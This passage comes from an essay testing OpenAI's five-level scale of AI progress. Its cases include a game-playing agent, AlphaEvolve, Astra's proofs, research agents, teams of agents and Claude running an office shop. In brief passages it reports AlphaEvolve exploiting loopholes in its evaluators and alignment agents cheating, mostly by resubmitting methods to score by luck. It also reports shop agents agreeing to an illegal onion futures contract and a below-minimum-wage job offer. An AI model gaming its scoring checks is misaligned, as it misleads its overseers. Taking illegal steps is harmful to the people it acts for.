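6. If it has nothing promising left to try, it takes the shortest known route to a screen where it does. Once it has run out everywhere, it moves on to the next group of patches.

The map lets a player recognise places it has already visited, which leaves far less to explore. Suppose a game has one token on an empty floor and four arrow keys. There are 4<sup>10</sup>, or about a million, ways to make ten moves, but the token can end up in only 121 places.

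With 4,000 moves per game, the map-keeping player solved ten levels across the three private games. A program that chose its moves at random solved six. The best entry based on a language model, which used GPT-4.1 to write code that played the games, solved five. When given eight hours, the map-keeping player solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels.

It solved 12 private levels in the official competition, fewer than its median of 16 in later runs, but still came third. Rudakov and colleagues blame a bug for the lower score. The player didn't record that it had tried actions that reset the level, so it could keep repeating them.

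GPT-4.1 was not a reasoning model, and GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect scores a year later show that language models can play such games. The map-keeping player also typically needed about 69,000 moves for one level. If a person needed 50, the player would score less than 0.0001% for that level under ARC-AGI-3's later scoring formula, and ARC Prize would have stopped it after 250 moves.

The method fails on larger games. Adding ten on-off switches to the room with the token multiplies the 121 places by 1,024, making about 124,000 possible screens, but the competition's time limit allowed at most 96,000 moves per game. The method also assumes that the player can see everything that matters and that an action on a given screen always has the same result, so it would fail at a card game. It never learns what a game is about, so it has nothing to carry over to the next level.

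### How general an agent has to be

The map-keeping player pursues a goal, takes a series of actions and responds to their results, so it is an agent under OpenAI's one-line definition. But it can't solve a single doctorate-level problem, which makes it a counterexample to the claim that level 3 requires level 2.

But a thermostat would refute that claim too, since it switches the heating on and off in response to the temperature. People who think agents need good reasoning mean something closer to Bloomberg's longer description, a system that can look after a user's affairs for several days. The map-keeping player couldn't book the trip to Lisbon, because web pages change between visits and it can't learn how a payment form works by trying every button.

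The capable people without doctorates whom Manheim mentions are better counterexamples, because people can handle many kinds of task. But like his grocery store, they show only that *expert* reasoning is unnecessary. Showing that a general agent doesn't need ordinary reasoning either would require a system that handles many kinds of task over several days but does badly on simple self-contained problems. DeepSeek's V3.1 isn't such a system, because it solved two thirds of the competition mathematics problems even in its quick mode.

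### How AlphaEvolve finds new algorithms

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is probably the best-known example of a machine that invents things without much autonomy. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a loop with a language model in the middle:

1. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and writes an *evaluator*, a piece of code that gives any version of the program a score.
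2. AlphaEvolve picks an earlier version from its database and puts it in a prompt, along with some other versions and their scores.
3. A language model suggests a change to the code. Gemini 2.0 Flash produces many quick suggestions, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro adds occasional better ones.
4. AlphaEvolve makes the change, runs the new program, and has the evaluator score it.
5. The new version goes into the database. High-scoring versions are more likely to appear in later prompts, but the database also keeps some variety so that the search doesn't get stuck.

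For many mathematical problems, the programs search for an answer rather than contain one. Each gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best answer so far. A single slow call to the language model can lead to a fast search through millions of candidates.

The best-known result is a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices (square tables) of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices using seven. A 4-by-4 matrix is a 2-by-2 arrangement of 2-by-2 blocks, so applying his method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49. According to Novikov and colleagues, nobody had improved on 49 for matrices of complex numbers in 56 years, at least with a method that also extends to larger matrices.

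AlphaEvolve also attempted more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75 per cent and beat it on about 20 per cent. At Google, it found a job-scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources.

### Which part did the inventing

AlphaEvolve did worse at matrix multiplication when Novikov and colleagues gave the language model the same starting program every time, and also when they used only a small model. Its full performance therefore depended on both building on earlier programs and using a more capable language model.

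Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tested the system on 67 problems. On a fairly simple one, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one but could still beat the published record for a few dollars. On a harder one, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. In some cases, occasional calls to a worse model helped, perhaps because its suggestions were more varied.

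AlphaEvolve also always did much better for users who were experts in the problem than for users who weren't. In one experiment, it looked for small Nikodym sets in a finite plane of *q*<sup>2</sup> points. A set is a Nikodym set if every point of the plane lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. Without a hint, AlphaEvolve left out only about *q* log *q* points. When the researchers told it that it was possible to leave out about *q*<sup>3/2</sup>, which is far more when *q* is large, but not how to do it, it immediately found much better sets and eventually reached that figure.

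Designing the evaluator also takes some invention. One problem is to arrange cylinders so that they all touch one another. The obvious score is the number that touch, but this gives no credit for near misses. Georgiev and colleagues got better results from a score based on the distances between the cylinders, which improves as they get closer to touching. When an evaluator had a loophole, such as checking only some of the points where a condition had to hold, AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited it instead of solving the problem.

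Georgiev and colleagues usually needed no more than a few hours to prepare a problem. But in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, a 2026 study, experts worked for many months to find the constraints and scores that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

The search deserves most of the credit for the new constructions, because nobody had found them before. But people chose the problems and worked out how to score the answers, which is often a large part of research. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve was best at results within reach of current mathematics, where success depended on finding the right combination of standard ideas. They doubt it suits problems that need a deep new insight.

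AlphaEvolve meets OpenAI's short definition of level 4, AI that can aid in invention, and arguably meets the longer one. It is less clear whether it is an agent. It acts, gets a score and tries again, and it worked for days to speed up part of the software that Google uses to train Gemini. But it can only change marked pieces of code and see how they score. It can't choose a different problem or tell a user that the evaluator measures the wrong thing.

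### New proofs from a language model

OpenAI's recent mathematics comes from general language models. The company announced ten results in August 2026, and its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes each as solving, or making substantial progress on, a long-standing open problem. According to the company, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, an internal version of Astra found the arguments, people worked with the model to turn them into manuscripts, and the model then formalised them, rewriting them so that a computer can check each step. The computing needed to find the solutions would have cost a customer about $2,000.

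In October OpenAI released a much larger collection, 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, with an announcement called *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many include proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. Even a correct Lean proof establishes only the statement written in Lean, so a mathematician still has to check that this statement matches the theorem in the manuscript and judge whether the theorem is interesting.

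An open problem in mathematics is a bit like an exam question that nobody has answered yet. It supplies everything the solver needs, so solving it is an extreme case of level 2 and also produces something new. In the August work, mathematicians had already posed the problems and people helped write up the answers, which is good evidence that one kind of invention needs little autonomy. But the work doesn't provide an example of an innovator that isn't an agent, because Astra is also a capable agent when it has the right harness.

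### Six days of research and two rejections

Research usually starts with a much vaguer question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested an AI agent on this kind of question with a *shadow evaluation*. They gave the agent the main question from an unpublished paper, then asked its authors to review the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. The agent couldn't look up the answer, and the reviewers had spent months on the same question.

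They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about controlling the personas that language models adopt. The other was about detecting when a model for tables of numbers receives new data unlike the data it was designed to handle. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, computing power for experiments, and web access.

The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed earlier work, fixed problems with rented computers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. People extended the deadline by a day, fixed a bug in the harness and asked for clearer writing. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction beforehand expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

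The reviewers still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and much like their own, but the agents gave up on the ambitious ones after small tests on invented or hand-picked data. One agent had planned to explore for about 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. The other tried several ways of detecting changed data, failed, and wrote a paper arguing that no such method could work.

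The agents also had access to AI reviewers. Their own reviewing program never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds, and raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing direction, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own harness, most of the problems recurred, although that agent used up its budget in just over two days.

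Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, which could have influenced the study's design and interpretation. They couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, and Astra came out only after the experiments. Still, better models alone might not fix the problem, because these agents already received good criticism and used it poorly.

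OpenAI's figures for its "research intern" suggest that agents need help even with clearly defined tasks. The company said in September 2026 that people had intervened in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully. Because these figures are about carrying out tasks, they mainly show that the agents' autonomy was still limited.

### The same model with a score to improve

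Claude Opus 4.8 did far better as a researcher when it had a number to improve. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) worked with Anthropic and used it to build "automated alignment researchers", agents that research how to make AI systems behave as people intend (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*). The agents worked on ten kinds of bad behaviour, one at a time, including deception and sycophancy (here, agreeing with a user's false beliefs).

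Four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results. A monitor checked the code for rule-breaking, such as training on the benchmark's own questions. The agent then trained a small language model for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the result, and all five agents could see the score.

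For each benchmark, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score).

The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares. With two benchmarks, that is the square root of the product of the two shares. A method that achieves 64 per cent of the possible improvement on one benchmark and 4 per cent on the other has an ordinary average of 34 per cent but scores √(0.64 × 0.04), or 16 per cent. An agent therefore can't get a high score by improving on one benchmark and neglecting the others.

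The agents reduced all ten kinds of bad behaviour. In each case, the best method also improved the model's score on another benchmark the agents had never seen. On seven of the ten problems, 28 experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't help.

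Chen and colleagues don't regard this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result is the best of about 150 attempts, so luck raises it. If all 150 methods were equally good and chance typically moved a score by two percentage points, the best score would be about five points too high. On three of the seven problems, no human proposal both improved the score and left the model's general abilities intact, so the agents had little to beat.

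The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent had resubmitted the same method, hoping to get a better score by luck. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating.

The methods were not very original. On sycophancy, 98 per cent used the same basic approach, taken from earlier research. An AI judge nevertheless rated the winning methods for two of the problems as slightly more novel than the human proposals.

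The contrast with the rejected papers seems to come mostly from the kind of problem. When each attempt takes half an hour and gets a clear score, an agent with mediocre judgement can try 150 ideas and keep the best. An agent with a vague question has to decide for itself whether an idea has failed or just needs a better test. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to check. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues worry in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that such research could look convincing and still contain serious errors that neither people nor AI systems notice.

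### Which orderings the cases rule out

The entries in this table are rough judgements. "Reasoner" means doctorate-level reasoning, as in Bloomberg's description.

| Case | Reasoner | Agent | Innovator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map-keeping game player | No | Only in small games | No |
| Capable person without a doctorate | No | Yes | Sometimes |
| AlphaEvolve | Not in general | Only at improving code | Yes, with an automatic score |
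| OpenAI's mathematics models | Yes | Yes, but the proofs needed little of it | Yes, in mathematics |
| Opus 4.8 on open research questions | Probably | Yes, for six days | No |
| Opus 4.8 with benchmarks to improve | Probably | Yes, in a fixed set-up | Yes, on measurable problems |

The game player and AlphaEvolve can't both be exceptions to the staircase, because they depend on different definitions of an agent. If narrow agents count, the game player shows that level 3 doesn't require level 2, but AlphaEvolve is also an agent and so fits the rule that innovators must be agents. If only general agents count, AlphaEvolve is an innovator that isn't an agent, but the game player is no longer an agent either. If innovators must also be general, AlphaEvolve doesn't count as an innovator, and neither system is an exception.

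Manheim's example doesn't have this problem, because people are general agents by any standard. It rules out any ordering in which agents must first reach doctorate-level reasoning. The rejected papers are compatible with OpenAI's order, because a Guttman scale allows a system to pass the first three levels and fail the fourth. They rule out only the idea that a system that reasons well and can work for days will therefore innovate well.

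A weaker ordering is consistent with all six cases. General agents may need ordinary reasoning, and open-ended research may need both reasoning and the ability to manage a long project. Inventing something that a computer can check doesn't seem to need general agency. Level 4 can therefore arrive before level 3 in mathematics and parts of programming, and well after it in research where nobody can write a program to evaluate the results.

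## Whether many capable agents make an organisation

Level 5 of OpenAI's scale, AI that can do the work of an organisation, may need no ability beyond those of a good agent. Someone with one agent that can do a skilled worker's job could run thousands of copies of it. If those copies can together do an organisation's work, level 5 follows almost immediately from level 3 (agents), and level 4 can arrive before or after level 5.

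### The copying argument

The argument has four premises:

1. One agent can do one worker's job.
2. Anyone who has one agent can run many copies of it.
3. An organisation is a set of workers plus whatever coordinates them.
4. Coordinating people or agents is also a job, so a capable agent can do it.

So enough copies of one capable agent can do the work of an organisation.

Suppose an office has 200 people who settle insurance claims and 20 managers who share out the work. By premise 3, the office needs only these people. Premise 1 provides one claims handler, premise 2 the other 199, and premise 4 the managers.

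Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave the best-known picture of the result in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagined millions of copies of one very capable model, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, and called them a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The copies could work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do. He assumed without argument that they could collaborate, so the essay gives little support to premise 4.

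Dwarkesh Patel does argue for it, in a January 2025 essay on fully automated firms. Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Dwarkesh* (2025) quotes him as saying that people pay too much attention to how clever individual models will be, and that the larger advantages come from being digital, because AIs "can be copied, distilled, merged, scaled, and evolved at unprecedented speed". Unlike a human company, an AI company could make a thousand copies of its best engineer, along with everything she had learned. It could also copy its chief executive, have the copies follow every project in detail, and merge what they learned. On this view, a firm of AIs would be better coordinated than a firm of people.

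The LessWrong commenters who replied to Manheim likewise thought that a good enough agent would be, or nearly be, an organisation.

Premise 1 isn't yet true of most jobs. An agent that can't finish long tasks reliably can't replace a worker, and Patel himself later complained that models don't improve with practice. That doesn't contradict his earlier essay, which describes firms after human-level AI exists. Premise 2 is true, although each copy costs money to run. The last two premises are doubtful, even if AI like Amodei's geniuses exists. In *Transformative AI and Firms*, Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs (2025) assume such AI exists in every field and still leave open how firms would organise themselves around it.

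### Work that has to wait its turn

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl described a limit on how much faster a job gets when more processors share it. The same limit applies to workers. Suppose a share *s* of the job must happen in sequence, and *N* copies can divide the rest equally among themselves. The job then goes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*) ÷ *N*).

Suppose launching a product would take one agent 100 days. Ten of those days go to steps that must happen in order, such as settling the design, ordering a sample and approving it. A thousand copies of the agent could do the other 90 days of work in about two hours, but the launch would still take a little over ten days, about 9.9 times as fast as with one agent.

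| Share done in sequence | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies | Unlimited copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Supporters of the copying argument have two good replies. The first is that AI agents can work faster as well as in greater numbers. If the ten days are spent thinking, agents that think ten times as fast need only one. Faster thinking doesn't help if the ten days are spent waiting for a factory to send the sample. Amodei himself lists slow experiments and other delays in the outside world among the limits on what his geniuses could do.

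The other reply is that organisations mostly use extra staff to do more work, such as settling more insurance claims, and only sometimes to finish one project sooner. The computer scientist John Gustafson made this point about processors in 1988. If the sequential part takes a tenth of the working day however large the business gets, 1,000 copies can do 0.1 + 0.9 × 1,000, or about 900 times as much work in a day as one. Amdahl's law is therefore a serious limit on research projects and product launches, but only a mild one on call centres.

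Both calculations assume that coordination takes no time or effort. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), the software engineer Fred Brooks pointed out that *n* people who all have to talk to one another have *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2 lines of communication. Eight workers have 28, and a thousand have 499,500. A hierarchy needs far fewer. If every manager has ten subordinates, a thousand workers need 111 managers and only 1,110 lines. But a fact that one worker discovers may have to go up through three layers of managers and down again to reach the colleague who needs it, and each manager may leave something out.

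### When every copy makes the same mistake

Organisations also improve their judgement by combining the views of many people. A bank might ask several people to value a building and take the average, since one person's overestimate tends to offset another's underestimate. Copies of one model share the same training, so they are likely to err in the same direction.

If each of *N* estimates has the same typical error, and the errors of any two have a correlation of *ρ*, the average is as accurate as the average of this many independent estimates:

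1 ÷ (*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*) ÷ *N*).

This is Amdahl's formula with the correlation in place of the sequential share, so the same table applies. With a correlation of 0.5, the average of 1,000 copies' judgements is about as accurate as the average of two independent judges'. If a single valuation is typically wrong by £100,000, the average of 1,000 independent valuations would be wrong by about £3,000, compared with about £71,000 for the average of 1,000 copies' valuations.

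The 0.5 figure is only an illustration, and the real correlation depends on the question. But different models do make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares more than 350 models and reports that, on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Copies of a single model probably give the same wrong answer even more often.

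An organisation can reduce the correlation by using models from several companies or giving its agents different information. The problem also matters less where someone can check the answers. If a reliable checker can identify a correct proof, only one of a thousand attempts needs to be correct. The calculation applies mainly to decisions such as whether to enter a new market or whom to promote, where an organisation has no checker and relies on several people's opinions.

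### Clever people and clever groups

Psychologists have studied whether capable members make a capable group. In 2010, Anita Woolley and colleagues looked for a general factor in the performance of groups, as Spearman had for individuals. They put 699 people into 192 groups of two to five and gave each group a variety of tasks, including brainstorming, visual puzzles, moral judgements and negotiating over limited resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. The first factor, which the researchers called collective intelligence, or *c*, accounted for over 40 per cent of the variance.

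A group's *c* was only weakly correlated with its members' average intelligence (0.15) and with the intelligence of its cleverest member (0.19). Each explained less than 4 per cent of the variation in *c* between groups. Groups did better when their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, and worse when a few people did most of the talking. If this is right, coordinating is a separate ability from doing the work, and premise 4 doesn't follow from premise 1.

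Later studies disagree. Christoph Riedl, Woolley and others combined 22 studies in 2021, covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They found strong support for a general factor, and the way a group worked together predicted it better than the members' individual skill did. Two earlier studies by other researchers went against the theory. Jordan Barlow and Alan Dennis (2016) didn't find the factor in groups that worked together online, although another team had found it in such groups. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta (2017) tested 312 people across three studies and found that groups differed in general ability, but individual intelligence accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences, and taking turns to speak had no effect.

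The larger body of data supports Woolley, though her own team produced much of it. Bates and Gupta's sample is small, but it supports the LessWrong commenters' view that groups are clever because their members are. The study designs also make a link with individual ability harder to find, because a group that meets for an afternoon has little time to discover who knows what, and volunteers for one study may not differ much in intelligence.

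These groups were made up of different people, not a thousand copies of one person. Copies would easily understand one another's habits, but they would lose the variety of knowledge that makes a group useful. The human studies are therefore mainly a reason not to assume premise 4, and direct evidence has to come from teams of agents.

### Experiments with teams of agents

Early teams of agents often scored barely better than a single agent on popular benchmarks, according to *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). To find out why, the researchers read 150 records of such teams at work, listed 14 kinds of failure, and used the list to label more than 1,600 records from seven popular systems. The failures fall into three groups: badly designed roles and instructions, agents that work at cross purposes, and poor checking of the result.

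In one case, an agent responsible for a phone app knew that the login name had to be a phone number but didn't tell the agent in charge, which kept trying the wrong name and never asked why the login was failing. Each agent could have done its own part, but they didn't share the information they needed. Clearer roles and an extra check improved one of the systems without changing the model, so the organisation caused at least some of the failures, though many remained after these changes.

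The main weakness of comparisons like this is that a team usually gets more computing power than a single agent. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, the most careful study so far, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave both the same total computing budget, tools and instructions. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In one kind of team, a manager assigned the work and checked it. In another, the agents discussed the work as equals. In a third, they worked separately, and a program joined their answers without comparing them. A fourth kind combined a manager with discussion.

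| Task | One agent's score | Change with a manager | Change with discussion | Change with no contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing companies' finances | 34.9% | +81% | +75% | +57% |
| Searching the web | 31.8% | 0% | +9% | −35% |
| Common office tasks | 62.9% | −1% | +6% | −11% |
| Planning in a Minecraft-like game | 56.8% | −50% | −42% | −70% |

The changes are relative, so the finance gain means a rise from 34.9 per cent for a single agent to 63.1 per cent for a team with a manager. The single agent had to search the news, then company filings, then other material, and ran short of turns before it had looked at enough, whereas a team could search them all at once.

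Making a wall in the game takes three steps: look up the recipe, place six blocks, and craft. A single agent did all three. A team with a manager split the work among three agents: one researched the recipe, one checked supplies that all of them could already see, and one did the crafting. Only the third agent's work helped, and the other two used up part of the budget. On repairing real software, every kind of team did slightly worse than a single agent, although those tests used only 20 tasks for each combination.

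Extra agents generally stopped helping once a single agent could solve more than about 45 per cent of the tasks. This is a problem for the copying argument, which starts from an agent that is good at the job. But the rule is only approximate. Discussion still helped a little on the office tasks, where one agent solved 63 per cent, and the formula Kim and colleagues fitted to all their results explains only 37 per cent of the variation in scores. It was much better at predicting which kind of team would do best, and was right for 87 per cent of the combinations they had held back.

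The teams' error rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent. The reported 17.2-fold growth in errors for teams without contact, and 4.4-fold for teams under a manager, estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, not how often the teams made errors.

Because the budgets were equal, Kim and colleagues tested whether a fixed amount of thinking is better divided or kept together. The copying argument involves more thinking in total, since someone who hires a thousand copies also pays for a thousand times as much of it. In 2025 Anthropic built a research tool in which one agent directs several others. It reported that the team beat a single agent by 90 per cent on the company's own tests, while using about 15 times as much text as an ordinary chat. This is a company's account of its own product, but the size of the gain suggests that a team can be worth having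 when it has a larger budget than a single agent.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) compared teams of agents of different sizes building web applications. Each agent read and wrote the least text in teams of about eight. In larger teams, each agent read and wrote more, and the total kept rising. This doesn't show that larger teams built worse applications, but the pattern resembles what Brooks saw in human programmers.

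Discussion can also make a team's judgement worse. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,211 failed discussions about medicine, finance, coding and other subjects. Many of the failures began when the agents first saw one another's answers. The agents settled on an answer too early, ignored the one agent that disagreed, or talked an agent out of a correct answer. In the earlier calculation, this means that talking had raised the correlation between their errors. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often discussion helped.

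### Swarms, and a rewritten program

People designed the structure of all these teams, but some newer agents seem to organise themselves. METR found that hundreds of OpenAI's agents coordinated with one another in July 2026 without anyone asking them to.

In One Useful Thing's *The Dot and the Swarm*, the management professor Ethan Mollick writes that he had expected companies to spend years working out how to manage groups of agents, but developments like this changed his mind. His main example is the proof that OpenAI announced in September 2026 for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for flowing fluids. OpenAI gave groups of agents different problems, moved them all to Navier–Stokes as they made progress, and used its coding system to pass the best ideas between groups. The thousands of agents did the rest of the organising themselves and exchanged about 2.7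 million messages in 88 hours. When Mollick wrote, nobody had formally accepted the proof.

If there were 10,000 agents, each sent around three messages an hour. Ten thousand agents form 50 million possible pairs, so most pairs can't have exchanged a single direct message. Evidently, either the swarm avoided Brooks's problem somehow or the work needed very little contact between agents. Mathematics plausibly needs little contact, because thousands of agents can try different approaches without interfering with one another, and a proof is easier to check than to find.

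Mollick thinks agents are easy to organise because much of management exists to deal with human problems, such as people having their own goals, hoarding information and competing for promotion. He concedes that the swarm and its owners would still have a conflict of interest, and that he doesn't know how well self-organising agents would handle the long, dull work that fills most of an organisation's time. The second concession is large, because most of the insurance office's work is dull.

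Porting software, which means rewriting it for a different language or environment, is closer to ordinary business. In July 2026 one engineer used about 50 agent workflows (set sequences of work for agents) to port Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser. This would normally occupy a whole team of programmers, so it is decent evidence that agents can replace much of a team.

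The port is also unusually easy to divide. The old program already shows what each part of the new one should do, so 50 workflows can proceed without much discussion, and nobody has to find out what customers want. Tests can catch many of the mistakes. The engineer decided what to build and whether the result was good enough, so the port shows that one person can do a team's work with the help of agents, but not that the agents could have managed without that person.

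### A shop with an AI chief executive

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let Claude run a small shop with real customers in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shopkeeper, a version of Claude called Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the office chat system, while people did the physical work. The shop lost money at first, partly because staff kept talking Claudius into discounts and it sold metal cubes for less than they had cost.

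For the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, the companies gave Claudius newer models, better records of stock and customers, and two AI colleagues. Clothius designed and sold merchandise such as T-shirts. Seymour Cash, the chief executive, had the task of making Claudius behave like a business. The shop also opened branches in New York and London, and the weeks in which it sold goods at a loss largely disappeared.

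The chief executive deserves little of the credit, and Anthropic thought the shop may have started making money in spite of it. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent after it arrived, but it tripled the number of refunds and doubled the store credit. It refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. At night the two sometimes drifted into long exchanges about eternity.

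Both agents were versions of Claude and both were too eager to please whoever was asking, so having one supervise the other added little independent checking. A checklist that required Claudius to research the price and delivery time before answering a product request helped more. Giving Clothius a separate line of business also worked well.

This was one experiment with 2025 models, and many of the customers were Anthropic staff who enjoyed trying to trick the shop. Newer models may be much harder to persuade. But in this experiment, copying a competent worker and making the copy a manager was not enough to produce good management. The useful changes were division of labour and written procedures, which people devised and imposed.

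### What an organisation needs besides workers

Premise 3 leaves out much of what makes a real business an organisation. The insurance office also has a licence, a bank account, contracts, a reputation, and people who are answerable when something goes wrong. Adding agents or making them cleverer doesn't provide any of these.

Some of them are legal. An AI system is not a legal person, so it can't own the shop or sign a lease in its own name. British law requires every company to have at least one human director. The American law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that a person could set up a certain kind of company, hand control to software and then withdraw, leaving a company with no human members. It is uncertain whether courts would accept this.

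Accountability depends on legal standing. After Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger about refunds for a bereavement fare, the airline suggested to a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 the tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay him about C$800. The threat of a fine or a lost licence gives people a reason to be careful, but it is unclear what would do the same for a program. In the office shop, the AI agents were willing to make two illegal arrangements that people would have had to answer for if they had gone ahead. Claudius and Seymour Cash were both keen on a contract that fixed the future price of onions, until an employee pointed out that American law has banned such contracts since 1958. Claudius also offered someone a security job at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage.

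Trust and access take time even where the law is no obstacle. A supplier lets a customer pay after 30 days because that customer has paid before. A new firm of a thousand agents has no payment history, and because the agents are copies, a serious mistake by one is a reason to distrust them all. The agents also need permission to see files, spend money and enter buildings.

Mollick describes a similar problem inside existing companies in *The Organizational AI Gap* (One Useful Thing). Executives tell him that teams of two or three people with AI now finish projects that used to take dozens of people months, and that this causes fights with the legal, marketing and sales departments. He writes that a company where 10,000 people each have a powerful AI has 10,000 private accounts and no organisational advantage. His own team added Claude to its chat system as a colleague. Although the model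 was very capable, nobody knew whether it was an assistant, an equal or a coordinator, so it took orders from everyone.

Hemanth Asirvatham and Elliott Mokski, who work at OpenAI but were writing for themselves, expect this problem to shrink as AI improves. In their October 2026 essay *The future of the firm*, they consider three places where AI could enter a company: beneath every employee, beside employees as colleagues, or between the executives and the staff. According to a detailed Korean summary, *AI는 조직도의 아래, 옆, 사이 중 어디로 들어올까* (2026), their main argument is that broadly capable AI is harder to build than a narrow tool but easier for a company to adopt, because a workforce learns how the company works and adapts to it, whereas a company has to learn how to use a tool. An executive could therefore bring in an AI that runs a whole department without redesigning the department first.

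That is a reasonable answer to the problem of access, since the executive can grant the permissions, but it is less convincing about adaptation. Claude in Mollick's chat system was a broad AI that somebody had simply brought in, and it didn't work out its own place in the team. The essay contains no new data and relies on economic arguments and invented characters, such as an accountant called Jace whose agents take over his spreadsheets.

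In their first scenario, each employee ends up with a small firm of agents, including a manager, an accountant and a lawyer, and acts as its board of directors. They add that even if AI could do everything, people might still insist that a human make the final decisions. OpenAI defines level 5 by the *work* of an organisation, so Jace's agents could reach it without having a bank account or a legal identity. The company would still sign the contracts, and Jace would still be responsible for the accounts.
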